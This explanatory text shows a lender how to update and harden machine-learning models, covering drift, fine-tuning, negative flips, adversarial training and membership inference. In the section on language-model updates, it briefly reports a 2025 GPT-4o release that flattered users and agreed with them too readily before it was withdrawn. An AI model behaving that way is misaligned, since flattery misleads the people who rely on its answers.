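Fitting a whole model takes more data than estimating a single rate, so the lender may want to update the model's parts at different speeds. It could learn the curves of its EBM from several years of loans and adjust only the constant every month. Raising the constant from −3.2 to −3.0 would increase the predicted risk for the applicant with a score of −2.1 from 10.9% to 13.0%. This works if everyone's risk has risen together, but not if only some groups' risk has risen.

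### Weighting models from different periods

Another option is to keep models from several periods and let recent results decide how much each one counts. Lu, Cheung and Tang (2017), in *Dynamic Weighted Majority for Incremental Learning of Imbalanced Data Streams*, use this approach for data that drift and in which one class is rare, as defaults are. Their method handles the data in chunks, such as a month of loans:

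1. It tests every existing model on the new chunk and multiplies the model's weight by 1 minus its error.
2. It deletes any model whose weight has fallen below 0.001.
3. It trains a new model on the chunk and gives it a weight of 1. The new model is itself a small ensemble, each member of which sees equal numbers of common and rare cases.
4. It predicts the next chunk by a weighted vote.

After five chunks of data, a model with an error of 0.2 on each chunk still has a weight of 0.33, while one with an error of 0.6 has a weight of 0.01. An old model's weight therefore falls slowly until the data changes, and then quickly. Because a weight can never rise, a model trained in one recession can't regain the weight it has lost by the next.

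The error in step 1 is based on the G-mean, which is the square root of the product of the model's accuracy on rare cases and its accuracy on common cases. A model that approves everyone has a G-mean of zero, even if very few people default.

Lu and colleagues compared their method with four others on four artificial datasets and two real ones, about electricity prices and rain. Their method had the best average G-mean on five of the six datasets, and its lead was significant on four. On the rain data, its G-mean was 0.66, against 0.57 for the next-best method. Its lead in AUC was smaller, and on three datasets its AUC did not differ significantly from that of the best other method. This suggests that part of the advantage came from where the method set the boundary between the classes, which a lender can also adjust by changing a threshold.

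### How a remedy for one problem worsens the other

Bayram and Ahmed cite this paper as evidence of side effects between robustness properties. Its best evidence concerns two of the rival methods.

One competing method stores old examples of the rare class and adds them to each new training set. In the first artificial dataset, both classes moved steadily through the feature space until the common class occupied the region where the rare class had been. The stored examples then made the model predict the rare class in the wrong region, and its average G-mean was 0.20, compared with 0.76 for the new method. A lender that reuses defaults from ten years ago to make up for a shortage of recent ones takes the same risk.

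Another competing method handles drift by restarting its learning whenever a detector reports a change. On the same data, it restarted so often that it probably never had enough rare cases to learn from. It predicted the common class every time and scored zero.

Rare classes also make drift harder to detect. Suppose 400 of 10,000 borrowers default, and a model flags 200 of them along with 300 people who repay. The 200 missed defaults and 300 false alarms give an error rate of 5%. If the pattern of defaults then changes and the model catches only 100, the error rate rises to 6%, although the model now misses three-quarters of defaults instead of half. Wang, Minku and Yao (2017), in *A Systematic Study of Online Class Imbalance Learning with Concept Drift*, warn that drift detectors based on ordinary error can become less effective on such data. They also point out that a method that favours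 the rare class has to keep checking which class is rare, because the proportions can change.

The experiments by Lu and colleagues fixed the rare class at 5% of every chunk, so they did not test a recession, when the share of defaults changes. Their method also needs the correct answers for each chunk before the next arrives, so the lender could use it to predict missed first payments but not defaults within a year. A follow-up method, described in *Adaptive Chunk-Based Dynamic Weighted Majority for Imbalanced Data Streams With Concept Drift* (Lu, Cheung and Tang, 2020), uses statistical tests to choose chunks large enough to train a stable model.

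### Why fine-tuning can make a model more fragile

Fine-tuning a pretrained network usually adjusts all its weights. Linear probing trains only the last layer, called the head, which turns the network's features into an answer, and freezes the rest.

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared the two on image datasets with ten distribution shifts. In one shift, networks trained on satellite images of North America classified images of Africa and Europe.

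| Method | Average accuracy on familiar data | Average accuracy on shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Linear probing, then fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Fine-tuning gained two points on familiar data and lost seven under shift. A tiny model shows why. Suppose the correct risk score is 2 × personal debts + 2 × business debts, and the model computes

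v × (a × personal debts + b × business debts)

Pretraining has set a and b to their ideal value of 1, so the model only needs a head v of 2. The loans in the lender's own training data all went to employees without business debts.

Linear probing keeps a and b at 1 and learns v = 2, which gives correct scores for everyone. Fine-tuning starts from an arbitrary head, say v = 0.5, and changes v and a together until v × a = 2. With very small steps, it ends at v = 1.29 and a = 1.55. But b stays at 1 because business debts were always zero in training. The fine-tuned model therefore scores employees correctly but weights business debts at 1.29 instead of 2, so it underestimates the risk of business owners who have them.

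Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion, and it suggests the remedy in the table's last row. If the lender first finds the right head by linear probing, later fine-tuning has little left to change. Stopping fine-tuning early did not solve the problem. Even when the team chose the stopping point using the shifted data, which nobody could do in practice, fine-tuning reached 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for linear probing.

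The loss depends on having good pretrained features and a large shift. With a weaker pretrained network, or a test set that closely resembled the training data, fine-tuning did better than linear probing on both kinds of data. The two-step remedy also involved a trade-off on the satellite pictures, where its accuracy was 4.7 points lower than fine-tuning's for North America but 4.8 points higher elsewhere.

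### Averaging the new weights with the old

A second remedy works after fine-tuning has finished. WiSE-FT, which Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, introduced, averages the original weights θ₀ with the fine-tuned weights θ₁:

θ = (1 − α) × θ₀ + α × θ₁

It is a close relative of the model soup, but one of the ingredients is the network from before fine-tuning. That network must already be able to do the task. CLIP can, because it can compare a picture with captions such as "a photo of a lemon" and choose the best match. These are the results for a large version of CLIP that the team fine-tuned on ImageNet:

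| Weights | ImageNet | Average of five shifted test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.6% | 73.4% |
| Fine-tuned | 86.2% | 68.6% |
| Half of each (α = 0.5) | 86.8% | 76.9% |

The average outperforms both of the networks it combines on both measures, so in this case the training method caused the conflict between the measures. Averaging may work partly because each network tends to be more confident on the data it handles better, which gives it more influence on the result there.

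Wortsman and colleagues also found that accuracy on the target data is a poor guide to how much accuracy fine-tuning has lost under distribution shift. Models fine-tuned with two different learning rates differed by 0.3 points on ImageNet but by as much as 8 points under shift. A team that tunes only on its own validation data would not notice the larger difference.

Later comparisons mostly support WiSE-FT. In *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning lowered a smaller CLIP model's average accuracy on three shifted sets from 62.6% to 60.4%. WiSE-FT raised it to 66.6%, above several newer methods. But on two sets of unusually difficult photographs, the original model scored higher than WiSE-FT, 52.5% to 50.0%.

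Averaging does not always repair the damage fully. *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification* (2024) describes a network that was 63.0% accurate on blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted photographs. Fine-tuning on paintings, sculptures and similar images cut this to 21.4%. Averaging with WiSE-FT raised it to 43.3%, while probing before fine-tuning reached only 22.5%.

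Evidence conflicts on whether WiSE-FT helps when the original model is weak. Wortsman and colleagues report a gain of 6.2 points under distribution shift on iWildCam, a set of wildlife-camera photographs on which CLIP does badly before fine-tuning. *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling* (2025) found that fine-tuned models did better on the same dataset without WiSE-FT. In searching videos by the order of events, the purpose-built method in *Teaching Time Without Losing General Retrieval* (2026) did better than WiSE-FT on most measures.

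Combining approaches can help a little. *Difference Vector Equalization for Robust Fine-tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2025) presents a training method that preserves the relations between the original features. Adding weight averaging raised the method's accuracy under distribution shift from 63.2% to 63.5%, and its accuracy on tasks outside the fine-tuning data from 63.7% to 64.6%.

WiSE-FT is easy to try because testing several values of α needs no further training. A team should include α = 1, the fine-tuned model alone, because averaging is sometimes unnecessary. *Winning the Leaderboard, Losing the Distribution* (2026) describes a speech-recognition team that prepared five mixtures as a precaution but did not need them.

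### Negative flips

All these measures are averages, so they don't show negative flips, which are cases the old model got right and the updated model gets wrong. If accuracy on 10,000 past cases rises from 90% to 91%, the number of negative flips depends on how much the two models' errors overlap.

| How the errors overlap | Cases fixed | Cases broken | Cases on which the models differ |
|---|---|---|---|
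| The new model's errors are all old ones | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| The errors are independent | 910 | 810 | 1,720 |
| The models share no errors | 1,000 | 900 | 1,900 |

Real updates usually fall between the first two rows, because some cases are hard for any model.

A related measure is prediction churn, the share of cases on which two versions of a model give different answers, regardless of which is right. In *Launch and Iterate* (2016), Milani Fard and colleagues brought attention to churn and distinguished the changes an improvement requires from unnecessary churn, in which gains and losses cancel out. Their remedy is to train each new model to stay closer to the predictions of earlier ones.

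Churn also makes it harder to tell whether an update is an improvement. Suppose that, in a test of 1,000 cases, the new model corrects 40 of the old model's errors but makes 30 new ones. The standard error of the difference is about √70, or 8, so the gain of 10 could easily be luck. If the new model corrects 11 errors and makes one new one, the gain is still 10, but the standard error is only about 3.5. With less churn, the lender needs fewer labelled cases to reach a decision.

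Retraining changes some of a model's predictions even when its design and data stay the same. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) compared two networks of the same design, trained on the same pictures from different random starting points. Both were 78.3% accurate, but they differed on 10.4% of the test pictures. Replacing one with the other would cause about 5% of the test pictures to go from right to wrong, called negative flips, with no gain in accuracy. Replacing AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, with a far more accurate one still gave a negative flip rate of 3%.

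### Training a model to break less

Simply copying the old model would remove all flips, but it would also remove all improvements. Yan and colleagues therefore developed focal distillation, which copies the old model more strongly where it was right. It adds this penalty to the ordinary training loss:

Σ [α + β × (1 if the old model was right, 0 if not)] × distance between the new and old outputs

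Setting β to zero gives ordinary distillation from the old model, while setting α to zero copies only its correct answers. The table shows the results of retraining the same small network on ImageNet. The old model's error was 30.2%, except in the last row, where an ensemble with an error of 26.1% took its place.

| Training of the new model | Error | Negative flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retraining | 30.3% | 6.4% |
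| Extra weight on cases the old model got right | 29.3% | 5.7% |
| Focal distillation | 30.5% | 2.4% |
| Ensembles replace both models | 26.0% | 1.7% |

Focal distillation removed almost two-thirds of the flips, which are cases the old model got right and the new one gets wrong, and raised the error by 0.2 points. Giving more weight to cases the old model got right helped little here and made flips more common on a dataset of plants and animals.

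The ensembles did best, although nobody trained them to agree with each other. Averaging works because it removes much of the chance variation between training runs. Suppose a model reads the employer's name on a payslip, and the correct name's lead over the highest-scoring wrong name varies between training runs, following a normal distribution with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. A single model gets the payslip wrong when the lead is negative, which happens 16% of the time. The chance of a negative flip, where the old version is right and the new one is wrong, is then 0.84 × 0.16, or 13%. Averaging four models halves the standard deviation, so the ensemble is wrong 2.3% of the time and the chance of a negative flip drops to 2.2%.

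By the same arithmetic, when the lead on a payslip averages −1, single models are right 16% of the time and often flip. Ensembles rarely flip because they are almost always wrong, so part of their stability comes from repeating the same mistakes.

The ensembles had about 16 times as many parameters as the single network. Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *ELODI*, try to keep the ensembles' stability in one model. For each version, they train several copies of the same design from different starting points and distil the group into a single network. That network has to match the group only on the highest-scoring classes, since a wrong answer in one version usually ranked high in the other. In an update to a larger network on ImageNet, this produced 29% fewer negative flips than earlier methods, without the need to run an ensemble. The lender would still have to train the whole group for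 every update.

Zhao and colleagues also found that flips between ensembles of mixed designs varied much more than those between ensembles of one design. Models of different designs tend to make different errors, which helps accuracy, so a team may have to choose between the most accurate ensemble and the most predictable update.

Flips can also affect security. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes inputs on which the old model withstands an attack but its replacement does not.

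### Updates to language models

A company that rents a language model often can't control when the model changes. Suppose a lender uses one to read payslips, and the supplier releases a version that reads more payslips correctly but writes "2,400 per month" where the old one wrote "2400". If the lender's software expects a plain number, it will fail on every application. Benchmarks of reading accuracy would not have predicted this failure.

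Developers' own tests can miss such problems. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users and agreed with them too readily. None of the tests that decided the release measured flattery. The company withdrew the update within days. It later said that its automated evaluations and a small user trial had looked good, although some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off.

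Researchers now also count negative flips in language models, both for new versions and for preference alignment, which trains a model on people's choices between answers (*Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers*, 2026). In *MUSCLE* (2024), Echterhoff and colleagues studied what happens to a company's fine-tuned model when the underlying language model changes. They reduced flips by training an adapter, a small set of extra weights, for the new version. They also argue that consistency matters even when both versions are wrong, because users learn to work around familiar mistakes.

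Another way to protect old answers is to limit what an update can change. In the work on abstention, a system that reads text and images learns to decline questions it can't answer. The model that produces the answers stays the same, so the update can only replace an answer with a refusal. The developers set the refusal threshold by measuring how many correct answers it would suppress on held-out images.

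Weight averaging also works for language models. In *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025), models trained on worked examples of reasoning became more accurate on a single try, but their answers became less varied, which makes repeated tries less useful. Averaging the weights of an early and a late version kept the late version's accuracy and much of the early version's variety. The averaged model was also a better starting point for reinforcement learning, and reached higher accuracy with less data.

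The lender can't average or retrain a model it only rents. It can ask the supplier to keep serving a fixed version and, before the supplier retires it, test the replacement on real payslips. The test should use the lender's own instructions and software to catch changes in format. Because a language model can answer the same question differently each time, the lender should also run the old version twice. If 2% of the old version's correct answers become wrong on its second run and 5% become wrong with the new version, the update accounts for about 3 of those 5 percentage points.

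### Choosing an update policy

The lender first has to decide when to retrain. It now does so every quarter, but it could also react to an alarm. With 400 loans a month and a normal rate of 5%, it expects 20 missed first payments. Suppose the true rate jumps to 7%:

| Alarm if missed payments exceed | False alarms when nothing has changed | Chance of noticing the jump in its first month |
|---|---|---|
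| 30 | about 1% of months | about 30% |
| 26 | about 7% of months | about 60% |

The lower limit reacts sooner and gives a false alarm about once every 14 months. That rate is acceptable if an alarm only prompts someone to look at the data, but not if it automatically releases a new model. Automatic updates can spread a fault quickly, as happened with Cloudflare's feature file.

Retraining on fresh data is often enough when the data has really changed. Engineers interviewed by Shankar and colleagues preferred this to advanced methods for handling distribution shift. The engineers also released new versions gradually to more users and added failures found in deployment to their test sets.

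The next choice is how much old behaviour to preserve. Suppose ordinary retraining fixes 400 cases and breaks 300, while focal distillation fixes 220 and breaks 140. The net gains are 100 and 80. If each extra correct decision is worth $400, and each broken case costs another $30 in complaints and staff time, the totals are:

- ordinary retraining: 100 × $400 − 300 × $30 = $31,000
- focal distillation: 80 × $400 − 140 × $30 = $27,800

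Ordinary retraining is better here, but distillation becomes better once a broken case costs more than $50. A broken case might cost little when it affects a new applicant, who never saw the old model's answer, and much more when an existing customer's credit limit suddenly falls.

Preserving the old model's behaviour does the most harm when that behaviour was wrong. Focal distillation uses labels to identify the old model's correct answers, and after concept drift those labels are out of date. If hotel workers' default rate has risen from 3% to 12%, a penalty based on loans from before the change encourages the new model to keep approving these workers. The lender should calculate the penalty only from recent loans, or switch it off for groups whose outcomes have changed.

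Refused applicants are a harder case, because the lender never learns whether they would have repaid. If the old model was too strict with self-employed people, the data has no labels showing that its refusals were mistakes, and a method that copies its outputs for those applicants will make every later version too strict as well. To detect such mistakes, the lender could approve a small random sample of applicants just above its risk limit and accept some extra defaults. It should also have people review a sample of negative flips before release, since in some cases the old label may be wrong and the new model right.

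## Hardening a system against attack and what it does to other properties

Some of the change in a lender's data is deliberate, because applicants learn what helps them get approved. The applicant the EBM refused at an estimated risk of 10.9% had a score of −2.1, including −0.3 from the bank balance. If borrowing money from a friend for a week moves that contribution to −0.7, the score falls to −2.5 and the risk to 7.6%, low enough for approval.

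With an EBM, the lender can find the worst case directly by setting the features an applicant can influence to the reachable values that lower the score most. The best remedy is often to change the data the model uses. An average balance over six months is much harder to inflate than the balance on one day, and may also predict default better. But an attacker controls every pixel in a photograph of a payslip, so there the lender has to harden the model instead.

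### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training looks for the model settings θ that give the lowest average loss L on the training examples. Adversarial training looks for the settings that do best when an opponent has altered every example:

minimise over θ: average of [ max over δ in Δ of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

Here x is an input, y the correct answer, δ an alteration and Δ the set of alterations open to the attacker. In image research, Δ usually contains every alteration that changes each pixel value by at most ε. ε is often 8/255, about 3% of the range from black to white, a change people barely notice.

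Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so the training program approximates it. It alters a picture in several small steps, each in the direction that raises the loss, and keeps the total change within the limit. It then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered picture. With three steps, each update takes roughly four times as much computation as in ordinary training.

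Researchers then report clean accuracy (accuracy on unaltered inputs) and robust accuracy (accuracy under the strongest attack they can find within the limit). On small datasets, hardening can improve both. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, saw this most clearly when training on a small number of handwritten digits. Sanderson and colleagues explain that models tend to overfit when they have little data, and that training on altered examples reduces overfitting. As the dataset grew, the hardened model's clean accuracy fell below that of a model trained in the ordinary way.

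### A case where accuracy and robustness must conflict

Tsipras and colleagues also constructed a problem in which no training method can produce a model that is both highly accurate and resistant to attack. Suppose a lender has a credit bureau record that points to the right outcome for 95% of applicants, and small alterations can't reverse it. The lender also has 900 weak features. Each has an average of 0.1 for people who will repay and −0.1 for people who won't, with a standard deviation of 1, so one feature alone is right only 54% of the time. The average of all 900 has a standard deviation of 1/√900, or 0.033, which puts 0.1 three standard deviations from zero, so the average is right 99.9% of the time.

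An attacker who can shift every weak feature by 0.2 turns an average of −0.1 into 0.1. The combined signal is then wrong 99.9% of the time.

Combining the record and the weak features in a cleverer way doesn't help. Suppose a classifier is wrong on at most 1% of unaltered applications. The record is wrong for 5% of applicants, so the classifier can be wrong on at most a fifth of those (1%/5%). It must therefore follow the weak features at least 80% of the time when they disagree with the record. The attacker creates the same disagreement for the 95% of applicants whose record is right, but now the weak features are wrong. The classifier still follows them at least 80% of the time, so the cases it gets right in this group make up at most 95% × 20% = 19% of all cases. For the other 5%, the record and the weak features are now both wrong. If the classifier's full 1% of errors on unaltered applications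 came from disagreements, it gets all of these cases wrong.

In general, if the reliable feature is right with probability p and the clean error is δ,

robust accuracy ≤ δ × p / (1 − p)

More data would not change this. The lender could instead use only the bureau record, which gives 95% accuracy with or without an attack.

### Splitting the error in two

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, divide the error under attack into two parts:

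robust error = natural error + boundary error

The natural error is the share of inputs that the model gets wrong without any attack. The boundary error is the share that it gets right but that a permitted alteration could push across the decision boundary. If a model misreads 600 of 10,000 payslips, and an attacker could make it misread another 1,900, the natural error is 6%, the boundary error is 19%, and the robust error is their sum, 25%.

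"Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy" illustrates the conflict between the two properties with an input that is a single number between 0 and 1, whose correct class alternates in stripes of width ε. A classifier that follows the stripes has no natural error, but an attacker who can shift the input by ε can always reach the next stripe, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that gives the same answer everywhere has a natural error of 50% but no boundary error, because an attacker can't change its answer.

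Their training method, TRADES, gives each part its own term:

loss = loss on the original example + β × largest change in output from a permitted alteration

When β is zero, this is ordinary training. A higher β moves the decision boundary away from the examples and usually lowers clean accuracy somewhat. The second term only penalizes differences between the model's responses to the original and altered examples, so it doesn't use the correct answer. TRADES won a 2018 competition that drew about 2,000 submissions.

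### Whether real data force the conflict

Striped data are artificial. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) measured how far apart the classes are in four real image datasets. It defined the distance between two images as the largest difference in any one pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Dataset | Usual attack limit ε | Closest two training pictures of different classes |
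|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 |

The figures for the last two leave out a handful of duplicates and very noisy pictures. In every dataset the distance between classes is more than twice the attack limit, ε, which is enough for a perfectly accurate and robust classifier to exist. Suppose a classifier assigns each picture to the nearest class. An attacker can move a picture of a dog at most ε away from the dogs, which leaves it more than ε from every other class, so the classifier still labels it a dog.

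The proof shows that such a classifier exists, but not how to train one. The classifier in the proof requires the distance to every possible picture of a dog, while a real network is trained on only a sample. Yang and colleagues found that the training methods that produced robust networks did far better on training pictures than on new ones. Adding dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, narrowed this gap and improved accuracy on both ordinary and attacked pictures. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) likewise concludes that the difficulty is in learning robust classifiers that generalise, and that the amount of training data matters a great deal.

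On standard image datasets, the conflict between accuracy and robustness to attack seems to come from the training method and the limited data. This does not contradict Tsipras and colleagues, who studied two classes that overlap. Credit scoring is probably closer to the overlapping case, because two people can submit almost identical applications, yet only one of them repays the loan.

Moshkovitz, Yang and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation*, found that most of the datasets they tried had a clear gap between the classes after fewer than 12% of the records were removed. An ordinary decision tree can still be fragile on such data, because a tiny change in the feature at its first split can send the input down a different branch. They therefore trained risk scores, which are scorecards with small whole-number points, on data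 to which they had added a little noise. These models were simpler and more robust than those of the competing methods, with comparable accuracy. A lender that already prefers readable models may therefore be able to harden them with little loss of accuracy.

### How large the gap is now

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests hardened image classifiers with a standard set of attacks called AutoAttack. These were some of its results in April 2026, with perturbations limited to 8/255.

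| Model | Dataset | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | CIFAR-10 | 94.8% | 0% |
| Early adversarial training (2018) | CIFAR-10 | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| TRADES (2019) | CIFAR-10 | 84.9% | 53.1% |
| Top-ranked model (2024) | CIFAR-10 | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| MixedNUTS, two combined networks (2024) | CIFAR-10 | 95.2% | 69.7% |
| Top-ranked model (2023) | CIFAR-100 | 75.2% | 42.7% |
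| MixedNUTS | CIFAR-100 | 83.1% | 41.8% |

On CIFAR-10, the top hardened model is only 1.1 points less accurate on clean pictures than the ordinary one. That comparison understates the loss from hardening, because the hardened model is a much larger network and its developers trained it with 300 million extra synthetic pictures. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 hardened models with ordinary ones. Against ordinary networks of the same or a similar design, the average loss in clean accuracy was 7.6 points on CIFAR-10, 17.5 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet, where the attack limit was half as large. Against the best ordinary model of any design, the losses were 12.0, 29.5 and 17.9 points. The first set of figures is the better guide to the effect of hardening, because some of the best ordinary models had far more training data, although about half of the matches by design are approximate.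 Only two hardened models were more accurate than their matched counterparts, each by 0.4 points.

Whether hardening is worthwhile depends partly on which ordinary model is used for comparison. The top hardened CIFAR-10 model loses 1.1 percentage points of accuracy on unaltered inputs and gains 73.7 on inputs that an attacker has altered. If a is the share of altered inputs, the hardened model makes fewer errors overall once 73.7a exceeds 1.1(1 − a), at about a = 1.5%. The break-even share is about 7% if the team could otherwise have used the best ordinary model, which has a clean accuracy of 99.5%. These figures assume that the ordinary model fails under every attack and that all errors are equally serious.

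Researchers are still reducing the loss of clean accuracy that comes with hardening. *Robust Alignment* (2026) reports training methods that improve both clean and robust accuracy over the methods they build on. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes an addition to existing networks that raised one network's accuracy by 4.99% under a combination of attacks but modestly lowered its clean accuracy.

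MixedNUTS combines an accurate network with a hardened one. A simplified version multiplies the hardened network's probabilities by 0.6 and adds 0.4 to the class the accurate network predicts. If an attack fools the accurate network, the right class still wins as long as the hardened network puts it ahead by more than 0.4/0.6, or 67 percentage points. If the hardened network narrowly misclassifies an unaltered picture, say by 20 points, the accurate network corrects it. This depends on the hardened network being much more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. According to *MixedNUTS* (2024), most strong hardened networks meet this condition. However, every prediction requires running two large networks.

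### Whether robustness carries over to other disturbances

If a model's prediction for an image holds under every change of up to 8/255, it also holds under every change of up to 4/255, because the larger set of changes contains the smaller one. The prediction may not hold under changes of up to 16/255, and training against larger changes reduces clean accuracy more.

Robustness also depends on how one measures the size of a change. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers. Changing each by 8/255, or 0.031, moves the picture a straight-line distance of 0.031 × √3,072, or 1.7. Another RobustBench category limits the straight-line distance to 0.5, but the attacker can change a single number by the full 0.5, which is 16 times as much as the 8/255 limit allows. Each category allows attacks that the other forbids, so good results in one don't guarantee good results in the other.

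Random noise is much weaker than an attack of the same size. If each of the 3,072 changes affects a linear score equally, an attacker can make them all move the score in the same direction, while random changes mostly cancel out and have the combined effect of about √3,072, or 55, changes. Hardening therefore protects against faint noise, but heavy noise, blur and fog change many pixels by far more than 8/255. Yin and colleagues found in 2019 that adversarial training made networks handle noise and blur better but fog and low contrast worse. The lender should test its payslip reader separately on blurred, dark and badly cropped photographs.

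Hardened networks also don't necessarily classify pictures as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) took four strong ImageNet networks, the best of which had a clean accuracy of 79.7% and a robust accuracy of 62.3%. They generated 1,008 pictures to which two of the networks confidently gave different answers, and asked 60 people to choose between the two answers. Each network matched people's choices about half the time, but the average had to be 50%, because exactly one of the two answers matches any given person's choice. A better test used 17 other hardened networks that had not been used to make the pictures. They matched people's choices 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

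### Predicting the side effects of a defence

Hardening can affect privacy and fairness as well as accuracy. *SoK* (Duddu, Szyller and Asokan, 2023) proposes a way to predict such effects, based on the conjecture that most of them come from overfitting and memorisation. A model overfits when it does much better on its training data than on new data. It memorises a record when it would probably get that record wrong without having trained on it.

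Their framework lists eight factors that influence overfitting and memorisation. Four concern the data: the number of records, rare cases and features, and how much the model relies on stable features, which keep their meaning when the data change. Three concern training: how smooth the loss is, how much the model's outputs differ between groups of records, and how far the records lie from the decision boundary. The last is the model's capacity, roughly its number of parameters.

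To predict how a defence affects a risk, a team looks for factors linked to both. If the defence and the risk both rise or both fall as a factor increases, the framework suggests that the defence increases the risk. If one rises and the other falls, it suggests that the defence reduces the risk. The table applies this rule to adversarial training and membership inference, an attack that works out whether a particular person's record was in the training data.

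| Factor | Link with adversarial training | Link with membership inference | Suggested effect on the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| More training records | + | − | Lower |
| More rare cases | − | + | Lower |
| More reliance on stable features | + | − | Lower |
| Larger difference in outputs between training and new records | + | + | Higher |
| Training records further from the boundary | + | − | Lower |
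| Higher capacity | + | + | Higher |

Four of the six factors suggest that hardening reduces the risk of membership inference, but experiments show that hardening increases it. A team using the framework can still reach the right answer, because the team is supposed to rely on the factor that an expert considers dominant, and membership inference mainly exploits differences in outputs. But someone who didn't already know the answer could easily have chosen the wrong factor, so the framework is more useful for deciding what to test than for predicting the results.

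Duddu and colleagues used it to make two new predictions, and both held. They expected that training a model to treat groups alike would make it harder to reconstruct people's data from its outputs. On census records with ten features, the attacker's reconstruction error rose from 0.85 to 0.95, while the model's accuracy fell from 84.4% to 78.0%. With 20 or 30 features, the fairness training barely affected the attack.

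They also expected explanations to reveal facts about the training data as a whole. An attacker who saw only the explanations tried to tell whether women made up 50% or 10% of the training records. With one explanation method, the attacker was right 81% of the time when there were 15 features, but only 50% of the time when there were 35, which is no better than guessing. The team chose these two cases because it already had the software for them, so the results are not a systematic test.

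Their survey of earlier experiments may be of more immediate use to a lender:

| Defence | Risks that tend to rise | Risks that tend to fall |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Membership inference, reconstruction of training data, unequal accuracy | Altered inputs |
| Removing outliers from the training data | Membership inference for the remaining records, unequal treatment | Planted training data |
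| Differential privacy (noise added during training) | Unequal accuracy; altered inputs, though results conflict | Membership inference, reconstruction |
| Training for equal treatment of groups | Altered inputs, planted training data, membership inference | Discrimination |
| Publishing explanations | Altered inputs, membership inference, copying of the model | – |

The last row matters most to lenders, because the law often requires them to give reasons. A lender could reveal less by explaining each decision only to the applicant and limiting how often one person can apply.

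### Privacy and unequal protection

Membership inference can reveal something sensitive, since anyone in the lender's training data once had a loan. The simplest attack guesses that a record was in the training data whenever the model gets it right. If half of the records tested really were, the guess is correct with probability

1/2 + (training accuracy − test accuracy)/2

In membership inference, an attacker tries to tell whether an example was in a model's training data. Suppose an ordinary model is 99% accurate on its training data and 95% on new data. An attacker who guesses that the examples it classifies correctly were in the training data would be right 52% of the time on an even mix of the two. A hardened model might have accuracies of 95% and 55% on altered inputs, and an attacker who altered the inputs before testing them would be right 70% of the time. Song, Shokri and Mittal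 showed in 2019 that attackers can exploit hardened models in this way, and that several defences made membership inference considerably easier. More training data reduces the problem by narrowing the gap between the two accuracies, according to research cited by Duddu and colleagues, while higher model capacity makes it worse.

Hardening can also protect some classes much better than others. Xu and colleagues reported in 2021 that adversarial training created large differences between image classes that ordinary training had treated more evenly, even when every class had the same number of examples. Duddu and colleagues add that the differences grow with the size of the attack the training guards against, and that more data or a different network design doesn't help. The survey *A.I. Robustness* (2022) notes that giving the weaker classes more weight in training can lower overall performance.

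An average can hide such differences. If a hardened payslip reader withstands attacks on 95% of printed payslips but only 60% of handwritten ones, and a tenth of payslips are handwritten, its robust accuracy is 91.5%. But a forger would choose handwritten payslips, where attacks succeed more often. Hardening can also improve fairness. Sanderson and colleagues point to text classifiers that became fairer when developers trained them to give the same answer after a change of words, such as "he" to "she".

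### Ensembles under attack

Combining models can spread gains in accuracy unevenly across groups, and it can also weaken privacy. Rezaei, Shafiq and Liu found in 2021 that deep ensembles tended to become more exposed to membership inference as they became more accurate. Averaging removes noise, which improves predictions but also helps an attacker tell which records were in the training data. Suppose a lender's model gives confidence scores that average 2.5 for training records and 2.0 for new ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. An attacker who guesses that every record scoring above 2.25 was in the training data is right 60% of the time. If the lender averages four models whose noise is independent, the standard deviation halves and the attacker is right 69% of the time. Publishing only the decision, without a score, removes most of this information.

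An attacker has to fool several models in an ensemble, but this adds little protection if the models fail on the same inputs. If an attack fools each of three models on 30% of payslips, and the failures are independent, it fools the majority on 22%. If it fools all three on the same payslips, the majority does no better than one model. The example with 900 weak features shows why shared failures are likely. Ordinary training leads every model to rely on those features, even if each model learns from different loans, so the same small shifts mislead them all. An attacker can also search for one alteration that works on the combined score. MixedNUTS gains its robustness from the hardened network it includes, not from the number of networks.

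"Ensemble everything everywhere", a defence proposed by Fort and Lakshminarayanan in 2024, gives a network the same picture at several resolutions and combines predictions from several of the network's layers. It did very well against standard attacks without adversarial training. Later that year another team, which included the security researchers Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, tested it with attacks designed for it, and most of the apparent robustness disappeared. The defence had mainly made the model's weaknesses harder for standard attacks to find.

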